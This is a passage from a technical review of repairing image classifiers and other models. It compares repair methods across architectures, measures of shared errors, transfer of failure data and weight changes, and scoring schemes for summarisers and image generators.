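| 944 | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.819 | 0.822 |

If a repair breaks 1% of the correct predictions, a score of 0.26 corresponds to a repair rate of about 15%, and 0.91 to about 84%. With 11 weights on CIFAR-100, RepTran scores clearly higher than the Arachne version. With 472 weights the two are level, and with 944 the Arachne version scores slightly higher. Of the eight comparisons of repair rates, only the one with 11 weights on CIFAR-100 showed a statistically significant difference.

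Arachne's way of rating weights carried over to the transformer quite well, but its rule for how many weights to change selected too few. A developer who tried Arachne as published would have wrongly concluded that the procedure does not transfer. Choosing weights by rating still matters, since changing 472 random weights scored only 0.141 on CIFAR-100 and 0.189 on Tiny-ImageNet. It seems to matter little which highly rated weights a method changes. RepTran and the Arachne version typically had few weights in common, yet there were hardly any errors that only one of them could reliably repair.

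One of the 18 tasks was to repair the most frequent confusion between two classes of CIFAR-100, in which the network gave 21 of the 10,000 test pictures the same wrong label. RepTran corrected 20 of them on average, a repair rate of 95.2%. But the repair also made the network mislabel 0.9% of the 9,118 test pictures it had labelled correctly, or about 82.

The repair therefore broke about four correct predictions for every error it was meant to fix. Ishimoto and colleagues do not count how many of the other 861 errors in the test set it fixed by accident. If it fixed none, accuracy fell from 91.18% to 90.56%. It would have had to fix 62 of them to keep accuracy unchanged. A developer could still want this repair if the confusion it targets were dangerous, such as mistaking a cyclist for a signpost, and the new errors were harmless.

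Such a trade is likely because the search scores each candidate by adding its average score on the correctly classified pictures to ten times its average score on the targeted errors. The repair pictures in this task included 19 targeted errors and, if the network was as accurate on them as on the test set, about 9,100 correctly classified pictures. One targeted error then counts about 4,800 times as much as one correct prediction. Ishimoto and colleagues found no significant difference when they lowered the factor from ten to one, but even then one targeted error counts about 480 times as much. A developer who wants fewer broken predictions would have to lower the factor much further or add up the scores of individual pictures instead of averaging each group.

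RepTran's repair rate also depended heavily on the kind of mistake. It averaged about 88% for confusions between two particular classes and 89% for pictures of one class that the network mistook for any other. For pictures of other classes that the network wrongly put into one class, it averaged only 48%. These pictures can be very different from one another, so the weight change that corrects one may do little for another. Comparing repair rates across architectures is therefore meaningful only when the failures are of the same kind. The groups of failures were also small, and some had only 8 test pictures, so one picture changes their repair rate by 12.5 points.

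Ordinary fine-tuning did at least as well as RepTran's search. Ishimoto and colleagues compared RepTran with PRoViT, a repair method for vision transformers. The simplest of PRoViT's three versions fine-tunes the same two layers until the network labels every targeted repair picture correctly. Its repair rate on unseen pictures was on average 10% higher than RepTran's in relative terms, and it took 84% less time, but its break rate was 20% higher. Ishimoto and colleagues call this overfitting, but that term doesn't fit well because the method corrects more unseen errors. The higher break rate is spillover, which mixing in ordinary pictures might reduce. The version that combined one pass of fine-tuning with a solver broke 20% fewer predictions than RepTran and repaired slightly more errors, but took 50% longer.

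### Which part of the network to retrain

It is easier to study whether the last layer, or any other fixed choice, is the right part to retrain in every architecture when several networks face the same change in their inputs. *ShadowTransfer* (Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri, 2026) provides such a test, although its networks do segmentation, labeling each pixel of an aerial photograph as shadow or not. The researchers trained each network on two of three American cities (Chicago, Miami and Phoenix) and tested it on the third, where it did worse than a network trained in that city.

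A segmentation network has an encoder, which turns the picture into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into a map of labels. To locate the problem, Mittal and colleagues retrained one part on a quarter of the new city's training pictures and froze the other. They measured how much of the lost quality came back:

$$R=\frac{q_{\text{retrained}}-q_{\text{before}}}{q_{\text{local}}-q_{\text{before}}}$$

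Here *q* is the overlap between predicted and true shadows, and *q*<sub>local</sub> is the overlap for a network trained in the new city. An *R* of 1 means full recovery, 0 means no change, and a negative value means retraining made the network worse.

| Network | Type | Decoder retrained | Encoder retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Vision transformer | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| OGLANet | Convolutional | 0.12 | 0.86 |
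| MAMNet | Convolutional | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Retraining the decoder helped DINOv3 but recovered almost nothing on OGLANet, while retraining the encoder helped OGLANet but damaged DINOv3. MAMNet is convolutional and recovered well when either part was retrained, so the difference between transformers and convolutional networks doesn't fully explain these results. The decoder result held up on satellite images of three other cities, where retraining the decoder improved shadow marking in all 18 tests of MAMNet and DINOv3 and worsened it in all 9 tests of OGLANet.

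DINOv3 differs from the other two in its training as well as its architecture. It learned its features from about 1.7 billion unlabeled images and was fine-tuned with a low learning rate. Mittal and colleagues tested both differences by giving MAMNet a ResNet-50 encoder and training four versions, pretrained with or without labels and fine-tuned with a high or low learning rate. Retraining the encoder recovered 0.80 to 0.87 in all four, so neither difference explains the negative value for DINOv3.

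The amount of original training data could still explain DINOv3's result. The ResNet-50 encoders had learned from 1.28 million pictures, less than a thousandth of DINOv3's total. Mittal and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the result to architecture alone, because none of their convolutional networks had comparable original training. The test may also put DINOv3 at a disadvantage, because a large transformer may need more pictures for retraining than the researchers used. They reset each encoder to its original weights before retraining it, so it had to learn the task again from little more than a hundred pictures while its decoder stayed fixed.

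The same networks also responded differently to methods meant to make them more robust to new places. With ordinary training, DINOv3 lost 7.6 points in a new city and OGLANet lost 7.9. MRFP+, which randomly alters the features during training, reduced DINOv3's loss to 4.9 points but raised OGLANet's to 14.0. ISW, which suppresses the features that react to colour and lighting, raised both losses, to 18.5 points for DINOv3 and 11.1 for OGLANet. MRFP+ harmed OGLANet more than any other network, which a test on DINOv3 alone would not have shown.

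Knowing which part to repair has not yet led to a much better repair. Mittal and colleagues designed a module with different components for convolutional networks and transformers. The average loss with this module was 6.42 points, compared with 6.47 for an existing method that adjusts the colours and contrast of the input images.

A decoder has many layers, so these numbers do not carry over directly to a classifier's last layer. They are still a reason to retest the choice of layers on each new network, even if the failure region looks the same.

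### The same planted faults in two architectures

*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* compares a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on faults that the researchers planted, so both networks have roughly the same kind of fault. An agent built on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 attempted the repairs. It could read the weights and run the network up to 50 times but could not use gradients, which rules out fine-tuning. An edit counted as a repair if it restored at least 80% of the lost accuracy.

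Repair results differed between the architectures once the agent no longer knew whether a network had a fault. In this harder round, some networks had no fault and some faulty ones had lost only a few points. The agent repaired 8 of 11 faulty ResNets and 5 of 12 faulty transformers. It declared four faulty networks healthy, all of them transformers that had lost between 1.4 and 2.6 points.

The likely reason is a by-product of how ResNet-50 works. Its batch normalisation layers rescale the features with means and variances recorded during training, and these stay in the file with the weights. The agent could compare them with the values it measured on new pictures. In its simplest form, the comparison for layer ℓ is

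$$d_\ell=\operatorname{median}_c\left|\log\frac{\hat v_{\ell,c}}{v_{\ell,c}}\right|$$

where *v* is the stored variance of feature *c* and *v̂* the measured one. If a typical variance in a layer is four times its stored value, *d* is about 1.4. The first layer in which *d* jumps is where the fault probably lies. A vision transformer stores no such record.

The researchers tested this explanation by giving the agent a record measured on a healthy copy of the transformer. With the record, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faulty transformers and missed none. When they repeated the test without it, the agent repaired 4 and again missed 4. Most of the transformer's disadvantage thus came from missing information that a developer can save in advance.

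The same study included an object detector that contains a ResNet-50, but the detector's stored means and variances do not match its own activations. The agent had repaired flipped kernels in all three ResNet-50 classifiers and in all three segmentation networks built on a ResNet-50, but in the detector it repaired none of three. The researchers did not test the cause here, as they had for the transformer, but knowing that a network contained a ResNet-50 was not enough to predict whether the repair would work.

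Even a repair with a known solution can differ between architectures. If the input images are rotated by 90 degrees, an edit can correct for this in a vision transformer by rotating the patch-embedding weights and the grid of position embeddings. The corresponding edit in a ResNet-50 restores only about 93% of the lost accuracy, because its layers move across the image in steps of more than one pixel, and the positions they sample no longer line up after the rotation.

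The agent undid faults that have a known inverse, but a weakness on dark photographs has none. The fine-tuning control is closer to the repairs that Sagar and colleagues made. For this control, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights on 500 labelled pictures and measured the share of lost accuracy that they recovered. A negative value means that accuracy fell further.

| Planted fault | Recovery by fine-tuning, ResNet-50 | Recovery by fine-tuning, vision transformer |
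|---|---|---|
| Noise in a few rows of weights | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Weights stored in the wrong axis order | 0.77 | −0.13 |
| Flipped kernels | 0.33 | −0.62 |
| Inverted brightness | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Colour channels in reverse order | 0.18 | −0.61 |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| Input channels of a layer shuffled | −0.20 | −0.36 |

The transformer recovered less in every row and for the four kinds of fault in the harder round. This is the most direct comparison of fine-tuning on the two architectures, but it does not prove that transformers are harder to repair. Faults with the same name can be in different places. For example, the flipped kernels were in one or more convolutional layers of the ResNet but in the first layer of the transformer. The optimiser and learning rate may also suit one network better than the other.

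Five hundred pictures are also very few for 1,000 classes, at most one for every two classes. When the researchers fine-tuned fault-free classifiers in the same way, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 13 points. A developer who repeats a repair on a new architecture can also fine-tune a copy on ordinary pictures only, to measure how much the training itself lowers accuracy.

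## Reusing failure inputs or weight changes from another architecture

Repeating a repair on a second network requires searching for failures and choosing settings again. Reusing the first network's failure inputs would avoid the search, and reusing its weight changes would also avoid the fine-tuning.

Reusing one network's failure inputs to repair another depends on both networks failing on the same inputs. If ResNet50 misclassifies a photograph but EfficientNetV2 labels it correctly with high confidence, the error term *p − y* is close to zero for EfficientNetV2, so training EfficientNetV2 on that photograph hardly changes its weights.

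### How to measure shared errors

Any two networks share some errors by chance. If each is right on 80% of photographs and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree on being right or wrong 68% of the time without having anything in common. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this with Cohen's kappa, a measure known as error consistency:

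$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *p*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of photographs on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and *p*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected by chance. If the networks agree on 84% of photographs and would agree on 68% by chance, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a κ of 1 means that the networks fail on exactly the same photographs. κ does not depend on which wrong label each network gives.

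Out of 1,000 photographs, these two networks would both be right on 720 and both wrong on 120, and each would be wrong alone on 80. Network B therefore fails on 120 of network A's 200 failures, or 60%, where chance would give 20%. For two networks with the same error rate *e*, the general formula is

$$P(B\text{ wrong}\mid A\text{ wrong})=\kappa+(1-\kappa)\,e$$

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two classifiers are equally accurate, κ is the probability with which one would have to copy the other's response, answering independently the rest of the time. With a κ of 0.5, network B copies half of A's failures and fails on 20% of the other half, so it again fails on 60% of the inputs that A gets wrong.

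When two networks differ in accuracy, κ cannot reach 1. With accuracies of 56.5% for AlexNet and 85.8% for EfficientNetV2, κ would be only 0.35 even if AlexNet failed on every photograph that EfficientNetV2 gets wrong. A low κ between these two networks would therefore be weak evidence that their failures are unrelated.

This example also shows that the usefulness of failure inputs depends on the direction of transfer, which κ does not capture. All of EfficientNetV2's failures would also be failures of AlexNet, but only 33% of AlexNet's failures would be failures of EfficientNetV2. Failure inputs should be more useful when they move from a more accurate network to a less accurate one, but a developer who replaces an old network with a better one needs to move them the other way.

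Estimates of κ are also noisy. Klein and colleagues compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping, where they randomly resample the test photographs with replacement and recalculate κ each time. Even with 400 photographs, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide. When they re-examined published comparisons of vision networks with people, they still found a gap between people and networks, but many of the differences between networks were not statistically significant.

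A κ computed over all photographs can also understate how much two networks' failures overlap within one failure region. If networks A and B each fail on 60% of dark photographs, B will fail on about 60% of the dark photographs that A gets wrong, even if κ within the region is zero. For data transfer, sharing the region therefore matters more than failing on the same individual photographs in it.

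### Whether different architectures fail on the same inputs

Jain and colleagues described a classifier's failures with captions and tested whether those descriptions apply to other networks. They trained a ResNet18 on 40% of ImageNet. For each class, they used the network's errors to choose one caption for the hard pictures and one for the easy pictures. They found, among other patterns, that the network depended on coat colour for the red wolf and on whether a person was holding the fish for the tench.

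They then measured the accuracy of other networks on the test pictures closest to each caption. A second ResNet18, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer were all less accurate on pictures near the hard captions than on pictures near the easy captions. The captions from the first ResNet18 worked almost as well as captions derived from a network's own errors.

This is encouraging for data transfer, especially because the vision transformer has such a different design. But the test shows only that the same groups are harder for all these networks. Another network could still have a much worse region that the ResNet18's captions do not describe. All the networks had also learned from ImageNet photographs, and the candidate captions described colours and surroundings rather than darkness or camera angle.

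More recent work measures the overlap of individual errors. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten architectures on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. The networks label each pixel, and the training and test pixels come from separate parts of the scene. The gap between the best and the worst architecture was eleven times the typical variation between repeated training runs, so architecture clearly affected accuracy. Yet the errors overlapped by 0.471 on average between pairs of architectures, and by 0.537 among the four strongest. (These figures are not κ values, because they include overlap due to chance.)

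In one run, all ten architectures mislabelled the same 1,779 pixels. About 83% of these wrong labels assigned pixels of one class to a second class, while the reverse error was rare. The two classes never appeared next to each other, so the networks probably confused them because they reflect light in similar ways. Fine-tuning any of the ten networks on such pixels might correct them, but it could easily make the network assign pixels of the second class to the first when it had previously labelled them correctly.

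*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports a smaller overlap, with an average κ of 0.23 between deep vision networks. If two networks each had an error rate of 20%, one would fail on 38% of the other's failures, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. The study computed κ for linear classifiers, so the overlap between the networks' own answers may differ.

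A very high rate of shared failures can be almost uninformative if the second network fails on nearly everything. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 three-dimensional objects, such as a school bus, in random positions and orientations. The classifier Inception-v3 correctly labelled a median of only 3.09% of the images per object. The researchers then tested two other classifiers on 1,350 of its confident mistakes for each object. The median error rate was 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50.

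These numbers overstate how much the networks share failures, because AlexNet's median error rate on *random* poses was already 99.67%. Choosing poses on which Inception-v3 had failed added only about 0.2 percentage points. The networks also tended to make different mistakes on the same image. AlexNet's wrong label matched Inception-v3's in 10.1% of cases, and ResNet-50's matched in 27.7%.

Alcorn and colleagues' test of YOLOv3 is better evidence, although the rate of shared failures is lower. YOLOv3 is an object detector trained on a different set of photographs. Across 13 objects, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, but on only 19% of poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence. Results varied greatly by object, with YOLOv3 recognising the school bus in 0.3% of the mislabelled poses and a pair of jeans in 70%.

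The researchers consider the possibility that networks fail on unusual poses because people mostly photograph objects in ordinary ones, so the networks seldom see the unusual poses in training. They searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs in an object's class for images similar to the difficult poses and found none. If missing training data causes the failures, networks of any architecture trained on similar photographs should have the same failures, and the same additional photographs could help all of these networks.

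Work on other kinds of models also suggests that shared training and design cause shared errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found larger error correlations between models that share algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of language models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they had the same developer, base architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. These findings are only an analogy for image classifiers, but they suggest that good networks trained on the same public photographs may share more failures than older, weaker ones did.

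Two networks that fail on the same image may need different repairs. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) examines the errors of several vision transformers on composite images. In some errors, the patches that show the object favour the right class, but the average over all patches favours another. In others, the network finds little or no evidence of the object. The smallest transformer, ViT-S/16, had the most errors of the second kind, while two larger ones had the most of the first. A method for recovering the evidence lost in averaging therefore worked better on some networks than on others. For the same reason, a last-layer repair might correct an image's classification in one architecture but fail in another whose features hold too little information about the object.

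### Training one network on another's failures

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) trained image classifiers partly on failure inputs from other networks. These were adversarial examples, pictures with tiny pixel changes computed from a network's gradients, as in the fast gradient sign method. Such changes partly carry over between architectures. Inception v3 mislabeled 22.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, 43.8% of pictures with changes computed for the related Inception v4, and 69.6% of those with changes computed for Inception v3 itself.

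The researchers compared an ordinary Inception v3 with versions trained on adversarial examples from different sources. They then attacked each version with examples from three networks not used in the training. The table shows error rates in per cent, and the last column gives the worst result over several attacks.

| Source of adversarial examples in training | Ordinary pictures | Examples from the network itself | Examples from unseen networks |
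|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| The network itself | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| The network itself and two others | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| The network itself and three others | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

Adding examples from two other networks lowered the error rate on attacks from unseen networks from 40.8% to 34.0%. On a second architecture, Inception ResNet v2, the error rate fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. So adding failure inputs from other networks can make an image classifier more robust to attacks from unseen networks than using its own failure inputs alone.

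The reason for this advantage probably doesn't apply to dark photographs, though. A network that trains only on its own adversarial examples can learn misleading gradients, so the attack produces weak examples and training becomes too easy. Examples from a network that is already trained avoid this problem because the network in training can't influence them. It also can't influence how a program darkens a photograph, so its own dark failures remain just as difficult.

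We also can't attribute the advantage to a difference in architecture. One of the two other networks was a separate, already trained Inception v3, and the other was a 50-layer ResNet. Adding a third network with yet another architecture lowered the error rate by only another 0.6 points. The researchers conclude that the main benefit comes from keeping the examples independent of the network being trained, and that variety adds little.

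The failures in Alcorn and colleagues' pose experiment look more like natural ones. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet plus 39,000 confidently misclassified images, 1,300 for each of their 30 objects. These images probably came from Inception-v3, since they match its failures in number and confidence, but the researchers do not state this. On random poses of the same 30 objects, the median error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 56.5%, the same as for the AlexNet that Sagar and colleagues used.

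If the images did come from Inception-v3, fine-tuning on another architecture's failures repaired AlexNet almost completely. But AlexNet had failed on nearly every random pose before fine-tuning, so images of randomly chosen poses would probably have worked about as well. The researchers did not run this control.

On seven new objects from the same classes, such as a different school bus, the repair reduced the error rate only from 99.81% to 89.2%, not to 6.7%. The researchers had put the difficult images into 30 additional classes and counted either the original or the additional label as correct. All these images had a plain grey background, so AlexNet may have learned to recognise the background and then tell 30 particular objects apart, which would not help it with other objects in unusual poses.

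Jain and colleagues repaired a ResNet18 that classifies small photographs into ten classes. They gave an image generator captions for hard images, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass", made 100 pictures per class, and retrained the last layer on these pictures together with the original data. As a control, they used pictures from generic captions, such as "a photo of a cat". Accuracy on real hard photographs improved more with the hard-image captions than with the generic ones. Overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8% with the hard-image captions and to 78.4% with the generic ones.

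However, they fine-tuned only the network whose errors the captions came from. Repeating the fine-tuning on a ResNet50 and a vision transformer would test data transfer, using the generic pictures as a control. The developer would not need the original failure photographs, because the caption alone is enough to generate or collect new ones.

### A closer comparison, from text

In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) made the comparison missing from these image experiments, but for text. In active learning, a model chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next, usually those it is least certain about. Lowell and colleagues trained one model on texts that another had chosen, then compared the result with training it on its own choices and on the same number of random texts.

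Their text classifiers were a support vector machine (SVM), a convolutional network and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. They also tested two models that find names in text, a conditional random field (CRF) and a neural network. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten runs that used 20% of the available texts for training. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except in the last row, which gives the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and falsely reported names.

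| Model trained | Task | Random texts | Model's own choice | Another model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Subjective or objective statement | 86.7 | 87.6 | 86.3 (SVM), 85.8 (convolutional) |
| Convolutional | Type of question | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 (SVM), 78.0 (LSTM) |
| Convolutional | Positive or negative product review | 74.1 | 74.8 | 74.5 (SVM), 71.5 (LSTM) |
| CRF | Names in mixed texts | 77.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 (neural network) |

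Training data chosen by another model sometimes worked better than data the model had chosen itself, and sometimes worse than random data. Across all the text classification results, data chosen by another model beat random data in only 37.5% of cases, compared with 60.9% for data the model had chosen itself. Results were better in named entity recognition, where both kinds of chosen data improved on random data.

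Lowell and colleagues' experiments only loosely resemble failure repair. They trained their models mostly on the selected texts, whereas a repair starts from a network that already works. They also selected examples their models were uncertain about, while Sagar and colleagues' agent looks for confident mistakes. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that examples chosen for one model are better than random examples for another. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) points out that researchers rarely test this, although a labelled collection often stays in use longer than the model that selected it.

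### The crossed test

For image repairs, a crossed test would settle the matter. A developer makes several identical copies of network B, then fine-tunes one on A's failures, one on B's own failures and one on ordinary photographs. The sets have the same number of photographs and the same mix of classes, and the training runs have the same number of steps. All copies then label the same new photographs from both networks' failure regions. These are invented results:

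| Photographs used to fine-tune B | B's failure probability in A's region | B's failure probability in its own worst region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary photographs | 28% | 41% |
| A's failures | 25% | 38% |
| B's own failures | 27% | 20% |

Fine-tuning B on A's failures lowers the failure probability in A's region from 40% to 25%, but only 3 of those 15 points are due to the choice of inputs, because ordinary photographs lower it to 28%. A's failures are also a poor replacement for a search on B. They lower the failure probability in B's worst region by 12 points, compared with 30 for B's own failures (last column).

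Controls of this kind can make a large difference in practice. In another of Jain and colleagues' experiments, on pictures in 20 broad classes, adding 100 pictures per class that their method had selected as hard raised a retrained network's overall accuracy from 69.6% to 72.0%. Adding random pictures raised it to 71.2%. Two thirds of the gain therefore came from having more pictures of any kind. (Overall accuracy understates the benefit of the selection, which was larger for the weak groups it was meant to help.)

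A fourth copy of B, fine-tuned on dark, rotated photographs whether or not A fails on them, would show whether A's actual mistakes add anything beyond knowing the region where they occur. If this copy also reached 25% in A's region, the developer would need to know only the region and could skip collecting A's mistakes. The developer should also fine-tune A on B's failures. Otherwise, a good result could mean that B is easy to repair or that A's failure photographs happen to be useful for any network.

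If exactly one of two fine-tuned copies is right on 10% of photographs, the test needs about 860 photographs for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between them. The developer should also repeat each fine-tuning run with the photographs in a different random order, since two runs on the same data can differ by a few points.

### Converting a weight change

Weight changes are harder to transfer than failure inputs because a weight is meaningful only for the feature it multiplies. A last-layer repair of ResNet50 has 2,048 columns, one per feature. Removing the last 768 would make the repair fit EfficientNetV2-S, which has 1,280 features, but each remaining column would then multiply an unrelated feature.

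A better way is to learn how the two sets of features correspond. The developer runs ordinary photographs through both networks and finds the table *M* that best predicts ResNet50's features *h<sub>A</sub>* from EfficientNetV2's features *h<sub>B</sub>*:

$$\min_M \sum_i \big\|h_A(x_i)-M\,h_B(x_i)\big\|^2$$

Here *M* has 2,048 rows and 1,280 columns. The converted repair is

$$\Delta W_B=\Delta W_A\,M$$

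which has 1,000 rows and 1,280 columns and therefore fits. On a photograph *x*, it changes EfficientNetV2's logits by Δ*W<sub>A</sub>M h<sub>B</sub>*. If *M* predicts ResNet50's features well, this is close to Δ*W<sub>A</sub>h<sub>A</sub>*, the change that the repair made in ResNet50. Any change in the constants *b* needs no conversion, because both networks have one constant per class.

The conversion can fail on the failure photographs because *M* comes from ordinary photographs, where two features may occur together even though they occur separately in dark ones. Including the failure photographs when computing *M* would make it more accurate on them. Using them without their labels would not amount to fine-tuning on the failures, but the developer would still need the photographs that weight transfer was supposed to make unnecessary.

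Even a perfect conversion gives EfficientNetV2 a correction for ResNet50's mistake. For a single training step on one photograph, the formula for Δ*W* gives

$$\Delta W_A\,M=-\eta\,(p_A-y)\,(M^{\top}h_A)^{\top}$$

and the error term *p<sub>A</sub> − y* belongs to ResNet50. Suppose ResNet50 took a dark goldfish for a starfish, and its repair raises the goldfish logit by 0.8 and lowers the starfish logit by 0.8. EfficientNetV2 takes the same goldfish for an orange, by a margin of 1.0. The converted repair raises its goldfish logit by 0.8 and does nothing about the orange, so the answer is still wrong by 0.2. Fine-tuning EfficientNetV2 on the photograph itself would have lowered the logit for the orange as well.

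Alcorn and colleagues' results suggest this problem could be common, since AlexNet and ResNet-50 usually gave a different wrong label than Inception-v3 did. Data transfer avoids the problem because fine-tuning uses the second network's own errors. Weight transfer is therefore most attractive when the failure photographs are private or lost, or when there are too many networks to fine-tune individually.

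For layers before the last, the conversion must also translate the outputs. If *N* maps the first network's outputs at one layer to the second network's outputs at the corresponding layer, the converted change is *N* Δ*W<sub>A</sub> M*. This requires first deciding which layers correspond, and a self-attention layer in a vision transformer has no obvious counterpart in ResNet50.

### Versions of one design and different designs

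Transfer is easier between two networks of the same design. They have tables of the same size, and often the main difference is the order of their features. If a table *P* reorders the hidden features of a two-layer network, then

$$W_2\,\phi(W_1x)=(W_2P^{\top})\,\phi(PW_1x)$$

so the network gives the same answers after the reordering, although most of its weights have moved. Matching two networks in this way is called re-basin. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) applies it to task vectors, the differences between fine-tuned and original weights. The method matches the attention heads and features of an old transformer to those of a newly trained version, reorders the task vector accordingly and adds it to the new weights. It needs no data, but it cannot move a change from ResNet50 to EfficientNetV2, because no reordering turns 2,048 features into 1,280.

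*LoRA-X* (2025) transfers adapters similar to LoRA between versions of Stable Diffusion. It keeps the adapter within the directions that the model's own weights use most and transfers it only at layers where those directions are similar in both models. In simplified form, for tables of equal size, the projection is

$$\Delta W_B=U_BU_B^{\top}\,\Delta W_A\,V_BV_B^{\top}$$

where the columns of *U<sub>B</sub>* and *V<sub>B</sub>* are the main output and input directions of the second model's weights. The projection removes any part of the change that lies outside these directions. It doesn't match features that mean the same thing but occupy different positions, so it works best when the two models have a common origin.

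*Cross-LoRA* (2025) transfers adapters between language models from different families, whose weight matrices can differ in size. It finds the main directions of both models' weights and uses a linear map between them to convert the adapter. The converted adapters modestly improved the second model's answers on multiple-choice tests. All the models were text transformers, so the result is only an analogy for transfer from a convolutional network to a vision transformer.

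These three methods transfer adapters and task vectors that carry a visual style or the ability to do a whole task, and none was built to transfer the repair of a failure region. A style or an ability can still be useful when only part of it transfers. A repair has to change the margins of particular photographs by particular amounts without making the classifier mislabel similar ones, so errors in the conversion are likely to do more harm.

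A sensible first test would use two copies of ResNet50 trained from different random starting weights. They have the same design and training data, so if a converted repair for dark photographs fails there, it is unlikely to work on EfficientNetV2. The converted repair should also work better than a random weight change of the same size and better than a converted repair for an unrelated weakness.

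## Repairs to image generators and text summarisers

Unlike an image classifier, a text summariser or image generator can have many good outputs for the same input, so developers have to choose a way of scoring its output before they can search it for failures. Sagar and colleagues ran their search and repair on two text summarisers, BART and T5, and on the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, with a different score for each task.

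### Summaries scored against a reference

BART and T5 are transformers that read a text and then write a summary word by word. The search agent could alter a text in 16 ways, for example by deleting a random word, adding misspellings or changing verb tenses. The program then compared the new summary with one that a person had approved, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. The agent's reward was

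$$R=(1-\text{BLEU})\times\text{length of the summary}$$

BLEU compares wording, so "The council rejected the bridge plan" and "Councillors voted down a new crossing" score zero against each other because they share no words, despite their similar meaning. Some alterations also change what the text means. If the deleted word is "not", a faithful summary of the altered text will differ from the reference and count as a failure. Because of the length factor, the agent also receives a larger reward for a 40-word summary with a BLEU of 0.3 (28) than for a worse 20-word summary with a BLEU of 0.1 (18).

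To repair BART and T5, Sagar and colleagues fine-tuned both models for three epochs with the same settings, including a learning rate of 0.00002. In BART, the alteration with the highest failure score changed from deleting a random word to repeating one. In T5, it changed from repeating a random word to removing punctuation, and it changed again after further rounds of fine-tuning. As with the classifiers' failure scores, these changes are weak evidence that fine-tuning either helped or harmed the models.

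Sagar and colleagues also report that the agent's total reward fell from 13,584.5 to −10,077 for BART and from 115,317 to −276,394 for T5, which they interpret as an improvement in BLEU. But under their formula, the reward can't be negative if BLEU is at most 1. Perhaps their program used a BLEU scale from 0 to 100, as many do. A summary with a BLEU of 30 would then earn −29 times its length, so the total would fall if the summaries got better or if they only got longer.

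Average BLEU for each alteration, before and after the repair, would be much easier to interpret. At the speeds Sagar and colleagues measured, testing all 16 alterations on 400 texts would take about 27 minutes for BART and 12 minutes for T5. Success on both models would still be modest evidence that the procedure transfers, because their designs are similar.

### Scoring pictures for bias and quality

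For pictures there was no reference at all. Sagar and colleagues asked people to rate each picture for bias and for quality, and rewarded the agent with the average product:

$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{bias}_i\times\text{quality}_i$$

Both ratings normally go up to 10, with −1 for an invalid picture, such as an all-black one. The agent was supposed to find prompts that produce biased, low-quality pictures. But if 10 means the best quality, a biased picture of quality 9 scores far higher than an equally biased picture of quality 2. The formula matches the goal only if raters rated bad pictures high on quality.

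A more basic difficulty is that bias has to be measured over many pictures generated from the same prompt, because a single picture of a male artist isn't biased. The bias appears only when a generator draws men in most of its pictures of artists.

As a cheaper alternative to human ratings, Sagar and colleagues compared the prompt with the picture in CLIP's shared space:

$$R=100\,\big(1-\cos(e_{\text{prompt}},\,e_{\text{image}})\big)$$

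where *e* is the list of numbers that CLIP gives for the prompt or the picture. This reward is high when the picture doesn't match the prompt. Pictures of a man and of a woman can match "a unique artist" equally well, so the reward is nearly blind to gender imbalance. Sagar and colleagues found that the agent learned similar behaviour from CLIP and from human ratings, and concluded that CLIP can stand in for people. It could also mean that the human ratings mostly reflected how well the pictures matched the prompts.

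### Twenty-seven combinations without distances

The agent filled three gaps in a prompt, choosing among three attributes (unique, distinctive, cool), three professions (scientist, artist, professor) and three places (corporate office, research center, classroom). Each of the 27 combinations could go into any of 21 base prompts, such as "Create an image of a ... brainstorming new ideas in a ...", giving 567 possible prompts.

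Sagar and colleagues accept that their test of a repair's effect at different radii doesn't apply here. The test measures how far the effect extends, which makes sense for rotations of a photograph because 10 degrees lies between 5 and 15 degrees. Words in a list have no such order. If the attributes are numbered 0, 1 and 2, "cool" seems twice as far from "unique" as "distinctive" is, but listing the words in another order would change these distances without changing any prompt.

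They still report one Wasserstein distance between the scores before and after each repair: 0.00134 for Stable Diffusion, 0.00089 for BART and 0.00248 for T5. One way to define such a distance without an order is to treat all combinations as equally far apart. The distance is then the share of the total score that moved,

$$W=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a\big|P_{\text{new}}(a)-P_{\text{old}}(a)\big|$$

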